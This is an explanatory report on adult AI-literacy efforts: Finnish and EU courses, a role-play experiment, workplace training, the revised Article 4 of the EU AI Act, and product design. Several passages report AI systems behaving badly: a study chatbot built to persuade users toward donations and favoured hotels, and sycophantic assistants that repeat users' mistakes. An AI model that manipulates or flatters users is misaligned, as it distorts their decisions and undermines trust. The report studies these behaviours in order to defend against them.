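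In 2019 Finland set out to train 1% of EU citizens in the basics of AI through an online course, Elements of AI. By spring 2021, 244,902 people across the EU had enrolled but only 15.9% had completed the course, according to FCAI's *Elements of AI online course now available in 21 EU countries*. That is about 39,000 people, or roughly one for every 110 the target required. Finland did much better, with about 2% of Finns, or around 110,000 people, completing the course, so the EU figure evidently leaves them out.

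In about three years, Finland's course, one of the most successful national courses for adults, reached little more of the population than schools would reach in one year, since each year-group equals about 1.6% of the adult population. The course is still the better way to reach fifty-year-olds, because they have already left school.

Finishing the course is also weak evidence that someone can use AI critically. Its six chapters explain what AI is, how machine learning and neural networks work, and how AI affects society. A learner earns the certificate by completing 90% of the exercises and getting at least half right. The University of Helsinki designed the course four years before ChatGPT, when few people had a chatbot to rely on. In Estonia, pupils who read a short explanation of how ChatGPT works did not clearly accept fewer of its wrong answers. An adult course built around explanation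 could have the same weakness, though this one takes 30 hours or more and goes much deeper.

People are far more likely to finish a course when someone supports them. FinEstAI, a Finnish-Estonian programme, taught nearly a hundred women over 50 who worked in fields such as management support, communications and human resources. It lasted over two months and combined online lectures with practical exercises, a hackathon in Tallinn and a workshop in Helsinki. Almost everyone finished, according to the Central Baltic Programme's *FinEstAI Training Programme Achieves Exceptionally High Completion Rate*. But the participants were highly motivated, and the organisers did not report what the women could do afterwards. Reaching 2% of Finns in groups of a hundred would take about 1,100 such programmes.

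### Playing the part of a language model

In December 2025, Fan, Ge and colleagues (2026, *Train Yourself as an LLM*) tried to make an explanation of AI more memorable by having adults act as the AI. They randomly assigned 274 American adults to one of two lessons. One group watched an 11-minute video on the history of AI. The other spent about 15 minutes playing the part of a language model going through the three main stages of training.

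In the first stage, participants guessed the next word in a text, as a model does when it learns from large amounts of writing. In the second, they answered questions by imitating sample answers. In the third, they chose the better of two acceptable answers and earned a reward for picking the one human raters would prefer. Some examples dealt with manipulation, including one in which participants produced persuasive messages about losing weight and saw how a model uses emotional appeals.

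Each person then rated their own AI literacy and talked to a chatbot that was trying to influence them. The chatbot asked for a donation to Save the Children, pressed for money for no charitable cause, or recommended hotels, favouring certain ones. The researchers asked people to treat the imaginary money as real.

| | Role-play | Video |
|---|---|---|
| Self-rated AI literacy (out of 70) | 55.2 | 51.4 |
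| Odds of being persuaded, compared with the video group | 42% lower | – |
| Change in trust in AI (7-point scale) | −0.43 | −0.37 |

A 42% cut in the odds is smaller than it sounds. It would lower the share of people who gave money to the chatbot with no good cause, among those who had watched the video, from 32.4% to about 22%. The true reduction in the odds could be anywhere from about 1% to 66%.

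The role-play raised people's self-rated AI literacy by more than half a standard deviation and made them harder to persuade, but those who rated themselves higher were no less likely to give in. Trust in AI did not predict the outcome either. Fan and colleagues conclude that the role-play worked in some way that their questionnaires did not capture.

One possible explanation is the material on manipulation. The role-play, unlike the history video, let people practise persuasive tricks shortly before a chatbot used some on them. Fan and colleagues acknowledge that a more closely matched comparison would help separate the effect of the lesson's content from that of its design. A fair test would give both groups the same examples of manipulation but have only one group play the part of the AI model.

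The role-play also made people less likely to go along with a chatbot collecting for charity, which the researchers accept may be a drawback. They see it as a sign of better judgement that people who had done the role-play rated the hotel chatbot as more truthful and socially responsible. That is doubtful, because the chatbot was steering them towards particular hotels. The experiment also did not test whether anyone could spot a wrong answer. For employers, its most useful result may be that a survey of AI literacy is a poor guide to how staff will behave.

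### Training at work and the duty in Article 4

Employers can require adults to attend training, which free courses cannot do. Few trials have tested how well such training works. *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination* reports that brief, expert-led training on the flaws in AI-made pictures helped analysts recognise real photographs as real. Earlier training of this kind had often made people more suspicious of real pictures. Because intelligence analysts judge evidence for a living, the same training may help other staff less.

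Prompting is an obvious skill for employers to teach, but the training helps only partly. Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy*, had 60 people rank options in a survival exercise, first alone and then with an AI assistant. Such assistants tend to be sycophantic, agreeing with whatever the user seems to think, and may repeat a person's own mistakes as advice. When people had been trained in prompting, the assistant copied their wrong rankings less often and gave better advice, but errors in the conversation still carried over into its answers. Koyuturk and colleagues conclude that training users may not be enough and that the systems need to change too.

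Article 4 of the AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, originally required providers and deployers of AI systems to ensure that their staff were AI literate. A provider develops an AI system or sells it under its own name, and a deployer is an organisation or person using one professionally. A hospital that gives its nurses a chatbot is a deployer, as is a school that uses one in lessons.

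The European Commission proposed in November 2025 to replace this duty with encouragement, according to Digital Watch's *AI Act strengthens training rules despite 2025 Digital Omnibus reforms*. The Council, which represents national governments, also wanted a voluntary approach, while the European Parliament wanted a stricter duty than the one that passed, according to A&O Shearman's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The compromise, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), took effect on 27 July 2026. It requires providers and deployers to "take measures to support the development of AI literacy" among their staff, but not to "guarantee any specific level of AI literacy of any individual". According to its preamble, strict obligations did not suit every organisation and weighed most on small firms.

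The change turns a duty to get a result into a duty to make an effort. The new duty is easier to meet but harder to evaluate, because a firm can comply without finding out whether anyone learned anything. The law sets no minimum training hours and requires no test. In its guidance on the old wording, *AI Literacy Questions and Answers*, the European Commission warned that merely asking staff to read a system's instructions might be insufficient. The Commission must now publish practical examples of how to comply. Including exercises with right and wrong AI answers could do more for critical use than the wording of the duty.

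Penalties are unlikely to make organisations comply with Article 4, the EU AI Act's AI literacy requirement. MuchSkills' *The EU just started enforcing AI Act Article 4*, from a company with a commercial interest in the subject, notes that the Act's list of fines does not include breaching Article 4 as a separate offence.

Article 4 covers little of ordinary life. People using AI for purely personal purposes are not deployers, according to the consolidated text in Eduverse's *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy*. A hospital must support a nurse's AI literacy at work, but nobody has a duty to teach her to use AI for personal questions, such as ones about her mother's tablets, or to teach her mother if she is retired. AI companies must support their own staff, not their customers. Parliament had wanted the Commission and national governments to support AI literacy in the wider population,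 according to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*, but the final Article 4 contains no such clause.

### Whether products should do the work

The case for leaving the job to AI companies starts with the fact that schools reach only one new year group at a time. A company that improves how its chatbot shows sources or uncertainty reaches all its users within days, including people who would never take a course. The improvement also doesn't depend on users remembering a lesson. Koyuturk and colleagues' result supports this view, since their trained users still could not keep errors out.

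The simplest product features have a poor record, however. Fan and colleagues cite studies in which labelling a message as AI-generated did not reliably reduce its influence. They also cite a 2024 paper by DeVerna and colleagues, which found that fact-checks from a language model can make people worse at telling true headlines from false ones. *Debunking fake news on social media* (Berger, Kerkhof and colleagues, 2025) found that corrections written for particular false stories mainly affect belief in those stories.

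Citations and stated doubt can mislead too. Doctors followed wrong advice much more often when it came with a citation. In tests by Kelly and colleagues, only a minority of the chatbots' wrong answers included a statement of doubt. A standing notice that the chatbot can make mistakes doesn't help people choose which answers to check, because it appears beside every one.

A chatbot that could flag its unreliable answers would be much more useful. Suppose it gives 1,000 answers, 20 of them wrong, and flags 40 as uncertain, including ten of the wrong ones. A user who looks up all 40 finds one error for every four checks. The pupils in the earlier example, who had learned to doubt more, needed about 13 extra checks to find each extra error, so in this case the chatbot's flags are a better guide to what to check than the pupils' suspicion.

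The user still has to do the checking, though, and know where to look. Ten errors would also remain among the 960 unmarked answers, and people might be less careful with those than before because they seemed certain. Only the user knows what is at stake. One person might ask about a painkiller out of curiosity, while another might use the same uncertain answer to choose a dose. People also decide whether to ask a chatbot before the product can help them, and its maker has little reason to encourage them not to ask.

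Adults need some skill in checking AI answers whatever companies do, but they need less if the products are well designed. Teaching people to open a link and read the relevant sentence is quicker than teaching them to find a source on their own. Governments could help by requiring companies to test whether the sources and warnings in their products reduce both over-reliance and under-reliance, and to publish the results.

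*Moving Beyond Willpower* (2026), an article for academic librarians, offers a way to combine the two. It accepts that lateral reading can work, but notes that people must make themselves do it each time, against habit and the pull of whatever is on the screen. It suggests teaching students to rearrange the information that reaches them. For chatbot users, that could mean saving an instruction to give sources for every medical claim, or putting a health service's website on the phone's home screen. A library could teach either in half an hour, and the change would keep working after the person forgot the lesson.
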